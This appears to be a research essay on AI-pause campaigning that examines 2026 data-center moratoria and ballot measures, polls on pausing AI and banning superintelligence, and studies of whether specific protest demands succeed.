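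Councilmember Debora Juarez told the meeting, "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers." Seattle City Council's official announcement, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026), quotes her as saying that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers". Her second statement is more accurate. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs data centers in the city, so the pause mostly affects developers who build for others.

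In Texas, companies had asked to connect projects needing 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record peak demand on the state's main grid. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). In response, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state to audit every project before any moved forward, and later extended the halt to environmental permits. Most of the projects could never have been built on the present grid, so the pause stopped fewer buildings than the volume of requests suggests.

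In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that officials were still approving some construction permits for data centers. The state's environmental agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Private citizens had caught a government breaking its own moratorium, and it would be very hard for them to catch violations of a limit on training compute.

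The end of the Texas pause was less clear. In November the agency began reviewing permits again because the grid operator had finished collecting information, although the operator did not plan to report its full findings until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that at least one permit quickly followed, for a $24 billion SpaceX data center. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws.

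### Protests and ballots

On 18 July 2026, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) calls the protests the first nationwide effort of their kind. The October walkout to "Freeze AI Now" reached about 50 cities and campuses.

HumansFirst, a conservative group co-founded by a former leader of the Tea Party movement, coordinated the July protests. It objected to an "unaccountable" buildout and, in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), to "unchecked expansion". Neither phrase is a demand for a moratorium, and a governor could claim to have met either objection by ordering an audit. The protests could still draw people who wanted a complete halt, because it was clear which buildings they were about.

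The demand was more exact in Washington State, where hundreds of people joined 19 events on 4 October to call for a statewide moratorium. The largest, in Spokane, drew 150 people, and about 60 attended one in Walla Walla, according to Common Dreams. In Wenatchee, organisers asked passers-by to initial a board under "YES" or "NO" and collected 24 yeses and no noes. The count is weak evidence of public opinion, but few AI policies could be put to passers-by as a yes-or-no question.

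The votes on 3 November were a better test. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for certain industrial projects, including data centers. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), 77 percent of votes across all the measures went against data centers, as did nearly 80 percent in Joliet, Illinois. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's count for the year to 4 November, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided favoured greater limits.

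The data-center measures won a larger share of the vote than the nuclear freeze, which won about 60 percent in 1982, but they were much smaller. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, put the total at 265,967 votes, or roughly 6,000 per measure, against more than 18 million for the freeze. Most of those votes were in places where someone might build a data center. Californians who voted for the freeze were asking their governor to write a letter, whereas many of the data-center voters were changing what a company could build in their town.

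The 77 percent also combines answers to different questions. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, sorted outcomes into "restrict" and "allow" even though the measures ranged from bans and power caps to zoning disputes and advisory questions. Many applied only to data centers above 25 megawatts or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction and halted all planned projects. It also describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A company could comply with the Kansas measure by changing its cooling system.

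### Buildings as a proxy for AI risk

People can vote for the same data-center moratorium without accepting each other's reasons. Allison Carney, who campaigns against a planned Amazon data center near Walla Walla, told Common Dreams that "everyone has their own concerns", including power bills, water, noise and wildlife, but that nobody trusts the company. At the Seattle hearings, a group of Amazon employees objected to the industry's race to build computing capacity "before regulations can catch up". HumansFirst's founder denounced both the data centers and, according to TechRadar, "the dangerous AI systems being built within them".

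Supporters who worry mainly about AI can also argue that building fewer data centers would slow AI progress. A rough calculation supports them. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms triple what each operation achieves every year. Together these multiply effective compute by twelve each year. If a national moratorium held computing power constant, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and after two years developers would have 9 times today's effective compute instead of 144 times. The moratorium would slow progress less than this at first, because companies could finish buildings already under way and move chips from serving customers to training. It could have a larger effect later, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms.

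But that calculation assumes a halt everywhere. Digital Realty, which builds and runs data centers, said New York's pause would probably push investment to other states, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Evan Sutton, an organiser in Seattle, expects developers to move first to unincorporated parts of the county and then to the rest of Washington, and wants a statewide rule so that residents don't have to play "whack-a-mole". Moving a data center to another state satisfies people worried about the local river but not people worried about superintelligence, since a model trained in Texas is available in Seattle the same day.

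Local limits may even help the companies that already have the most computing power. The National Law Review reports early signs that existing data centers are becoming more valuable because new limits protect them from competition. Their owners can keep training models. Outsiders can count the buildings, but they would need inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips to tell which ones are being used for training.

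The purpose of each pause is clearest from the conditions for ending it. New York will resume issuing permits once it has standards for electricity, water, air and noise. Seattle wants new zoning rules, and Texas wanted data about its grid. Only the federal bill makes construction wait for rules on AI safety. A company that brings its own power plant, recycles its water and pays for a new school could satisfy most of the local objections without accepting any limits on the AI it trains.

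Critics of the 1963 test ban made a similar complaint, that moving the tests underground had reduced public anger by reducing the fallout. Something like this has begun with data centers. In March 2026 President Trump agreed with Google, Microsoft and other companies to keep their electricity costs off household bills, and Hochul's plan includes a formula to help towns start negotiating what a developer should pay them. Campaigners who care about AI risk would then have to persuade their neighbours to keep opposing a building that no longer costs them anything. But the neighbours might never have joined a campaign about AI risk alone, and the pauses they won give legislators some time to write rules on other issues.

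## What polls show about concrete AI demands

Americans have voted on local data-center measures but not on a pause in AI training or a ban on superintelligence, so the evidence of public support for those demands comes from polls. Most restrictions on AI win majority support in these polls, but the size of the majority depends on which other answers people can choose and, as with the nuclear freeze, on the information the question gives first.

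### Pause, slow down or stop

In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 American adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67 percent in favour, 16 percent against and 17 percent not sure. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its own survey, *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), in which just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

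A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave people four choices. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 percent would keep the present pace and 5 percent would speed up, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News.

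While 77 percent wanted slower development, only 30 percent chose the answer closest to a pause. Many people who say yes to a pause would apparently prefer a slowdown if the poll offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports similar results from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the common answer was to slow it down.

A campaign can fairly claim that about two-thirds of Americans would accept a pause, but legislators can usually choose a milder option, as the House could when it first voted on the nuclear freeze.

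### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72 percent), independents (70 percent) and Republicans (63 percent).

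The question combined a pause on "advanced" AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result cannot show whether people wanted both. Common Dreams does not mention the bill's limit on training compute when it describes the question. Few respondents could have judged that limit anyway, so most people who support one are trusting someone else to choose it.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

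Together, the two groups form a 64 percent majority for the kind of ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute released alongside the poll. But they would disagree once a company produced convincing evidence of safety. The survey also found that a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway.

Older polls found similar support. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans* reports that 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. That year the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, also found that 63 percent favoured banning AI smarter than humans.

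Yet only 49 percent of respondents to the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey said that AI was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Another 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it too slow and 19 percent were uncertain. It is odd that more people supported a ban than thought AI was developing too fast. The most likely explanation is the format of the questions. People could call the pace "fine", whereas the question about a ban mainly asked whether they agreed with it, and some people tend to agree with any proposal in a survey.

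### Testing, licensing and treaties

Safety rules get more support than pauses. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

The words about slowing down seem to remind people of the drawbacks, but many would welcome a slowdown. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A question that mentioned higher prices or a later cure for a disease would have been a harder test of support for safety standards.

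"Independent safety standards" could also describe very different laws. The question did not specify whether a company must pass a test before it releases a model, who would write the test, or what would happen to a model that failed. Supporters of a strict licence and supporters of a law that only requires an outside audit could both cite the 86 percent. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered something closer to licensing. Three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation, and the institute says they preferred oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation by the industry.

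Evidence on treaties is thinner. A 2025 poll by Gallup and the think tank SCSP found majorities for independent testing by experts and for developing AI in cooperation with other countries, but cooperation is a much weaker commitment than allowing inspectors into data centers. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a more specific proposal, an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and found a bipartisan majority in favour. People who support that ban may still have no opinion on a treaty about training runs.

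### Data centers

Pollsters asked about data centers more than any other AI demand in 2026, and opposition grew during the year. In March, nearly half of Americans strongly opposed building one in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July.

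Most of these questions are about a data center nearby, and a person can oppose one without wanting a national moratorium. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 66 percent opposed new data centers in the United States and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. The small difference suggests that most opponents did not simply want the data centers built in another town.

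Other national questions got weaker answers. In June, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,531 people whether building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, and only 33 percent agreed (Volcovici and Lange, *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows*). Those who disagreed may have wanted slower building rather than a halt. When Morning Consult asked people that month to choose between two policies, 45 percent wanted to stop building data centers in order to reduce electricity demand, while 38 percent wanted to keep building and increase the electricity supply (RealClearPolling, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 2026).

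The number of opponents also depends on how easily people can avoid taking sides. The think tank ITIF, whose president opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, commissioned a survey with the polling firm Public First. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46 percent opposed new data centers in their communities and 26 percent favored them, which leaves 28 percent on neither side. In the ABC poll's national question, only 4 percent took neither side.

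A CNBC poll in October suggests that opposition to data centers does not necessarily mean support for a pause in AI. Among people who identified with President Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But 40 percent of the same group would oppose a data center within ten miles of home, and only 29 percent would support one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

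### The rival polls on SB 1047

The clearest case of wording deciding a poll's result comes from California in 2024. In July the AI Policy Institute asked Californians about a bill that would make developers of advanced AI run safety tests and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 59 percent, with 20 percent against and 22 percent not sure. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll and found 28 percent in favour, 46 percent against and 26 percent neutral.

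Supporters led by 39 points in one poll, and opponents led by 18 in the other. Sampling error could explain only a few points of that 57-point gap. The Chamber gave respondents no argument for the bill. It told them that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them.

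The Chamber's description was also misleading, because the bill's cost and compute thresholds already excluded small start-ups. The AI Policy Institute's description was closer to the text, but it included only the attractive parts and left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the possible effect on open models.

Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so nearly everything they knew about it came from the question. The polls therefore measured responses to two different descriptions of the bill. Pollsters would have had less room to describe a shorter, plainer bill so differently, though the Chamber could still have warned about jobs.

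### China, cost and lost benefits

Mentioning competition with China does not automatically turn people against restrictions. In its 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute presented five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does, and Vox reports that most respondents rejected each one.

Recent polls are more mixed. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, which helps explain why so few want to stop developing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly less than half call competing with China an "extremely" or "very" important government priority, while about 80 percent say the same of keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. If that figure includes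 people who answered "somewhat important", as Quinnipiac's figure on guardrails does, the polls may not disagree.

It also matters how campaigners answer the claim that America needs data centers to compete with China. In *Views of AI and data centers*, the progressive polling project Navigator Research tested two replies. A reply about building data centers in a way that protects consumers and makes technology companies pay their fair share had a net rating of +44, while one calling for the country to "slow or stop" construction had +4. The second demand was clearer, but it was also larger and came with an attack on billionaires, so the 40-point difference cannot be due to clarity alone.

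Even a small cost can change how people answer a poll. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support for a local data center halved when the pollster said it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. At $25, 48 percent of the people who had been open to a data center said they would oppose it. Polls on pausing AI seldom mention comparable drawbacks, although a pause would have some too. CBS News found that people expect AI to lead to medical breakthroughs, but that finding doesn't show how many years they would wait for one.

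Some answers barely change with the wording. In April 2023 YouGov described a six-month pause to Americans in several ways, and each time between 58 and 61 percent were in favour. In another AI Policy Institute poll from that year, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development whether the question was short or detailed, although the share who wanted to speed it up was 8 percent with the short question and 15 percent with the detailed one. Changes in emphasis seem to affect answers much less than one-sided arguments or a new alternative.

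### Do concrete demands do better?

The table arranges national results from the strongest support to the weakest.

| What the question proposed | Other answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | Less important or unimportant | 91% call them very or somewhat important |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | Oppose | 86% |
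| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, 2026) | Oppose | 68% |
| A pause until regulations are stronger (Verasight, 2025) | Oppose, not sure | 67% |
| No new data centers in the country (The Pulse of NH, 2026) | Support new ones | 66% |
| Stop building data centers (RealClearPolling, 2026) | Keep building and add electricity | 45% |
| Stop powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | Slow down, keep pace, speed up | 30% |
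| Never develop superhuman AI (Transformer, 2025) | Allow it once safe, among others | 30% |

Nearly every restriction wins a majority when the alternative is to reject it. The three that fall short were all offered alongside another policy. In Morning Consult's question, that policy was to build more. In the other two, it was a milder restriction, which drew people who might otherwise have accepted the strict one.

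The table doesn't show that concrete demands are more popular, since the vaguest proposal, guardrails, has the most support. But the vague proposals are also the mildest, so the concrete ones may have less support because they are stricter. To separate the effects of vagueness and strictness, a pollster could randomly show half the respondents a vague demand, such as "slow AI down", and the other half an exact one of similar strictness, such as a two-year halt to building new models, with the same answer choices.

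High support for a vague demand is also less useful to a campaign. When 80 percent of people want AI to stay under human control, any company or politician can agree with them without changing anything. The 45 percent who would stop the building of data centers want something specific, and anyone can check whether a governor has done it.

### Support and salience

People can support a demand without caring much about it. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). More than half of voters later told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were not the most important issue.

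These results are consistent because the questions differ. Someone can call several issues a major factor but can choose only one as the most important. Some polls don't list AI as an option, so voters who care most about it can't say so. In the CNN Voter Poll, for example, people chose the top issue from the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

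Reason's writer, who favours data centers, thinks the issue mattered more than the 3 percent suggests, because people worried about electricity bills may name the cost of living as their top issue. That is plausible for data centers, but it would not apply to superintelligence, since people don't receive a monthly bill for it.

It is much harder to show that AI changes votes. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails. But the question described only the candidate's position on AI, and real candidates also have a party and views on taxes and abortion. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had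 also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trust neither to handle it well, and in the ABC poll, which worded the question differently, 49 percent did. Politicians could still win these people over, but for now a voter who wants a pause may not know which party would deliver it.

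Most people with strong views favour restriction. In Verasight's poll, 36 percent strongly favoured a pause, while about 5 percent strongly opposed it. But more people were unsure (17 percent) than opposed a pause, and an opposition campaign could try to persuade them as well as the 31 percent who favoured a pause only "somewhat".

### Polls that campaigners pay for

Advocates commission many of these polls because newspapers and universities rarely ask about a particular bill. A sponsor can choose how to describe the bill, how to order the questions and which results to publish. A larger sample does not correct for these choices. Polling 2,000 people instead of 1,000 would have reduced the margin of error on the Chamber's question, but the result would have been just as misleading.

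A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute's figure of just under two-thirds for a pause is close to Verasight's 67 percent, and Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the letter or the bills, found an even larger majority for slowing down or stopping. Results that are unwelcome to the sponsor deserve extra weight. ITIF had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it reported that data centers were the least popular of ten kinds of local development.

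An advocate's poll can show that people accept a demand when its supporters describe it, but not whether they had thought about it before or would still accept it after hearing from the other side. Campaigners who plan to put a demand to voters need to know this too, and can use polls to look for weak points, as Harold Willens did with the Californian freeze measure.

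## What research on protest movements says about specific demands

Polls show what people think of a demand. Sociologists have studied what happened to groups that made demands, and whether those that asked for something small and definite won more often.

The best-known study is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). According to Fuller's summary of the field, Gamson randomly selected 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged the powerful in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Random selection matters because researchers who choose their own cases tend to choose famous winners.

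Gamson measured success in two ways. "Acceptance" meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented. "New advantages" meant that those people got what the group had sought. Together the two measures give four outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents do not accept the group | Preemption | Collapse |

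If an AI company invited PauseAI to its safety meetings but changed nothing, it would have co-opted the group. Fuller reports that 49 percent of the groups Gamson studied won most or all of the advantages they sought.

In a chapter called "The strategy of thinking small", Gamson reported that groups with a single issue tended to do better than groups with several, and that groups that wanted to displace (remove or destroy) their opponents usually failed. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analyzed 53 groups statistically and found the same about displacement, and that groups with many strong allies did better than those fighting alone.

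The test-ban campaign's demand was small in this sense, since the weapons laboratories could have kept operating under a ban on tests. A ban on superintelligence would let AI companies keep selling their existing products, but it would end the project that some of them were founded to pursue. Those companies might fight it as hard as they would fight being closed down.

But Gamson's categories don't measure how exact a demand is. "Develop AI safely" counts as thinking small because it raises one issue and displaces nobody, even though no one can check whether it has been met. A treaty that closed every AI company by a fixed date would be checkable, but it wouldn't count as thinking small because it would displace all of those companies.

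Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980) and concluded that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success. Timing mattered more, because groups tended to win during national crises. If he was right, an AI campaign's success may depend less on how its demand is worded than on whether there is another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. An exact demand could still help then, since legislators in a hurry could copy it into a bill.

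Fifty-three groups are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Suppose half of them had a single issue and won 60 percent of the time, while the other half won 40 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in seven such samples.

James Button came closer to testing the effect of clarity in his 1978 study of the 1960s riots in American cities. He concluded that violence was more likely to bring change under five conditions, one of which was that the demands were "relatively limited, specific, and clear". The others included a government with enough resources to meet the demands and a public that sympathised with them. These conditions make sense, but they are broad, and the one about demands combines three different qualities.

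### Problem, remedy and motive

A second body of research looks at how movements persuade people. Sociologists use the word "frame" for the way a movement interprets events in order to win support. In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford divided this work into three tasks:

- diagnosis, which names a problem and who is to blame for it
- prognosis, which proposes a remedy
- motivation, which gives people a reason to act

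Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed the many studies using these ideas. Oliver and Johnston (2000) discuss the criticism that the scheme owes a lot to older work on ideology, but it is still useful for identifying what a demand does. "Stop training models above 10²⁵ operations" is a prognosis. It gives people no reason to worry about large models or to give up time to march against them. Snow and Benford, quoted in Ciurel (2018), point out that people can agree on a problem and its solution and still do nothing.

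Some evidence suggests that a clear diagnosis and remedy help. Daniel Cress and Snow studied fifteen organisations that campaigned for homeless people, and found that articulate, coherent accounts of the problem and the solution were the most important factor in whether an organisation achieved its goals. Drawing on that study, Polletta and Chen (2011) write that clear and focused frames are more likely to persuade people to join. Cress and Snow's study is the best evidence here that clarity helps, but clarity may not have caused the success, since well-run organisations may both explain themselves better and win more.

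Benford's work on the anti-nuclear movement suggests how a definite demand could motivate supporters. Activists can stress how severe and urgent a threat is, how much people can do about it, and why they have a duty to act, but these appeals can undermine one another. According to NPTEL, an Indian programme of university courses, activists who emphasised the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat became less confident that they could do anything about it. Campaigners who warn that AI could kill everyone face the same difficulty. A demand that a town council could grant next month, such as one about a building permit, might make supporters feel less helpless, though it seems small compared with a threat of extinction.

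### Disputes inside the disarmament movement

In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), Benford sorted the movement's internal arguments into disputes about the problem, the remedy, and how to present the case persuasively.

Freeze campaigners disagreed about whether to blame militarism in general, whether to seek disarmament instead of arms control, and whether ballot measures should mention social spending.

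The freeze's short text let people work together despite these disputes. Politics Outdoors notes that the proposal brought together radical pacifists and arms-control experts who were out of power. A pacifist could support it as a first step towards abolition and an expert as a way to stabilise deterrence, and neither had to persuade the other. A detailed treaty would have been harder for both to support, because each new clause on submarines or spare parts would have given someone a reason to leave.

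This kind of unity is valuable because internal splits were one of the clearest causes of failure in Gamson's sample, a finding that later analyses confirmed, according to Fuller. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics answered questions about what makes movements succeed, and infighting and a lack of clear political objectives ranked as the most important internal threats. These are opinions about movements in general. One respondent, who had studied the subject for more than 35 years, rated all six goals in one question "moderately important" because he thought the answer always depended on the context.

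Marullo's *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* surveyed American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 and found that, as the movement shrank, they shifted from demands like the freeze towards broader themes such as global interdependence. This is weak evidence that vagueness weakened the movement, because the Soviet Union collapsed between the two surveys, which removed one of the two parties to the freeze and much of the public's fear.

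### Occupy Wall Street

Occupy Wall Street is the usual example of a movement that grew large without specific demands. *Adbusters*, the Canadian magazine that proposed the protest, had asked "What is our one demand?" and suggested a presidential commission on the influence of money in politics. Protesters occupied a park near Wall Street on 17 September 2011 but never agreed on a single demand. Their declaration at the end of that month listed grievances against corporations. The protest spread to hundreds of cities before the police cleared the New York camp in November.

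Occupy Wall Street's lack of a demand may have helped it grow. Someone with student debt and someone who had lost a house could both say they belonged to "the 99 percent" without having to agree to a policy on banks. Some participants also argued that making demands would mean accepting the authority of politicians they considered corrupt.

Occupy's effect is much harder to judge. Its defenders say it made inequality a central subject in American politics, and journalists and candidates did talk about inequality more afterwards. Its critics reply that the movement led to no major law, which can also be true. Because Occupy had not said what would satisfy it, politicians had no demand to accept or refuse, and supporters could not tell whether they had won.

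In 2012, a year after Occupy, fast-food workers in New York went on strike for $15 an hour and a union. In 2016 New York and California passed laws to raise their minimum wages to $15 in stages. Workers could check their payslips for the raise, and they could also see that they had mostly failed to get a union. Occupy may have prepared the public for the wage campaign, but unions also paid for much of the organising, so it is hard to know how much Occupy contributed.

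### Estimates for AI protest

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Harrison (2023) looked for earlier protests that might show whether AI protests can work. Harrison chose technologies whose backers or dangers resembled AI's, then estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
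|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific emissions reductions (2019) | 40–70 |
| Harvard's geoengineering test in Sweden does not go ahead | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops (late 1990s) | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards the freeze movement's position | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power (2011–2023) | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer (1970s) | 5–25 |
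| The superpowers sign nuclear treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons (1990s) | 5–15 |
| Governments strengthen the treaty on CFCs (from 1990) | 1–10 |

If Reagan had a 30 percent chance of changing course without the protests, the estimate in the table would mean that the protests raised that chance to between 50 and 70 percent.

These ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are by his own account personal judgements based on two to five hours of research per case. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. The numbers are most useful for comparing cases, because any general optimism would affect them all. They are lower for treaties than for actions one government took on its own, which is discouraging for campaigners who want an international pause.

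Harrison did not rate how specific the demands were, and his estimates show no clear link between specific demands and success. In the protest against Harvard's experiment, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, made one of the most specific demands possible. They asked the researchers to cancel a trial balloon flight that would release no particles, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. But a university gives in more easily than a company with billions of dollars at stake. Harrison estimates that the European campaign against genetically modified crops did nearly as well as the Harvard protest, with a message he describes as mostly about injustice.

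Kazakhstan is the clearest example of what an exact demand can do. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov began protesting against Soviet nuclear tests at the Semipalatinsk site. According to Harrison, the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled that year, and the site closed two years later. President Nazarbayev acknowledged that the protests were key to the closure. It is far less certain how much they influenced the country's later decision to give up its weapons, because American diplomacy and money also played a large role.

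### Winning the demand and losing ground

A movement can get what it asked for and end up worse off. In 2015, students protesting against racism at the University of Missouri demanded the removal of the university system's president, and he resigned. The conflict angered state legislators, who imposed financial sanctions, and bad publicity put off applicants. The university ended up with fewer Black students and less money to teach them.

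Students at Yale made similar demands at about the same time, including a new name for a college that honoured John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery. Yale first set up a process for such decisions that alumni and donors could accept, then renamed the college, and the change lasted. The demands were about equally easy to check in both places, so ease of checking does not explain the difference.

A movement can also fail to win its specific demand but still influence policy, so judging it by that demand alone can be misleading. In the 1930s the Townsend movement wanted the government to pay $200 a month to Americans over 60. Congress never adopted the plan, but the sociologist Edwin Amenta argues that the movement helped win government pensions.

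### Why the evidence is weak

Researchers disagree about what counts as success even when they study the same movement. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of how the civil rights movement affected equal employment laws. One counted the bills' sponsors in Congress and found that protest made no difference. The other measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. Kolb also complains that scholars write about strong and successful movements far more often than about failures. Benford (1997) criticised his own field for neglecting systematic empirical studies.

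Hindsight makes the demands of successful campaigns look simpler than they were. People remember "votes for women" as a simple demand, but the British law of 1918 gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property qualification, and campaigners had argued for decades about which women to include. Historians shorten the winners' demands because everyone already knows the outcome. If AI campaigners ever win a treaty, "pause AI" may look just as simple.

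The hardest problem is separating the effect of a specific demand from that of a moderate one. A one-year halt to building data centers in one city is both specific and moderate, so its success would not show which quality had helped. Demands with only one of these qualities are more useful to study. For example, the climate group Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, which was specific but close to impossible. In 2019 Parliament set a target of 2050, so the campaign did not get the date it demanded, although Harrison thinks the protests probably led to stronger policies.

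### Turnout and accountability

A vague demand could lose a movement supporters or let its targets avoid acting. The evidence that it loses supporters is mixed. Clear frames seem to help with recruitment, but Occupy drew large crowds without a demand. In 2026 the conservative protests against "unchecked expansion" of data centers spread much further than the marches for Stop the AI Race's far more exact demand, probably more because data centers had angered their neighbours than because of the wording.

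In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover found strong evidence that large turnouts and nonviolence help protesters achieve their goals. A broader slogan may therefore be worth some loss of precision if it brings twice as many people.

Vague demands more clearly weaken accountability, because a government can claim to have met one by announcing a review. They also make it harder for campaigners to claim credit, which Politics Outdoors describes as essential because others rarely give it to them.

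The British group Just Stop Oil avoided both problems. It asked the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, and Labour adopted that policy before winning the 2024 election. Labour's leader had condemned the group's tactics and might have chosen the policy without the protests. But supporters could see that the government had accepted their demand, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil declared victory and announced the end of its street protests.
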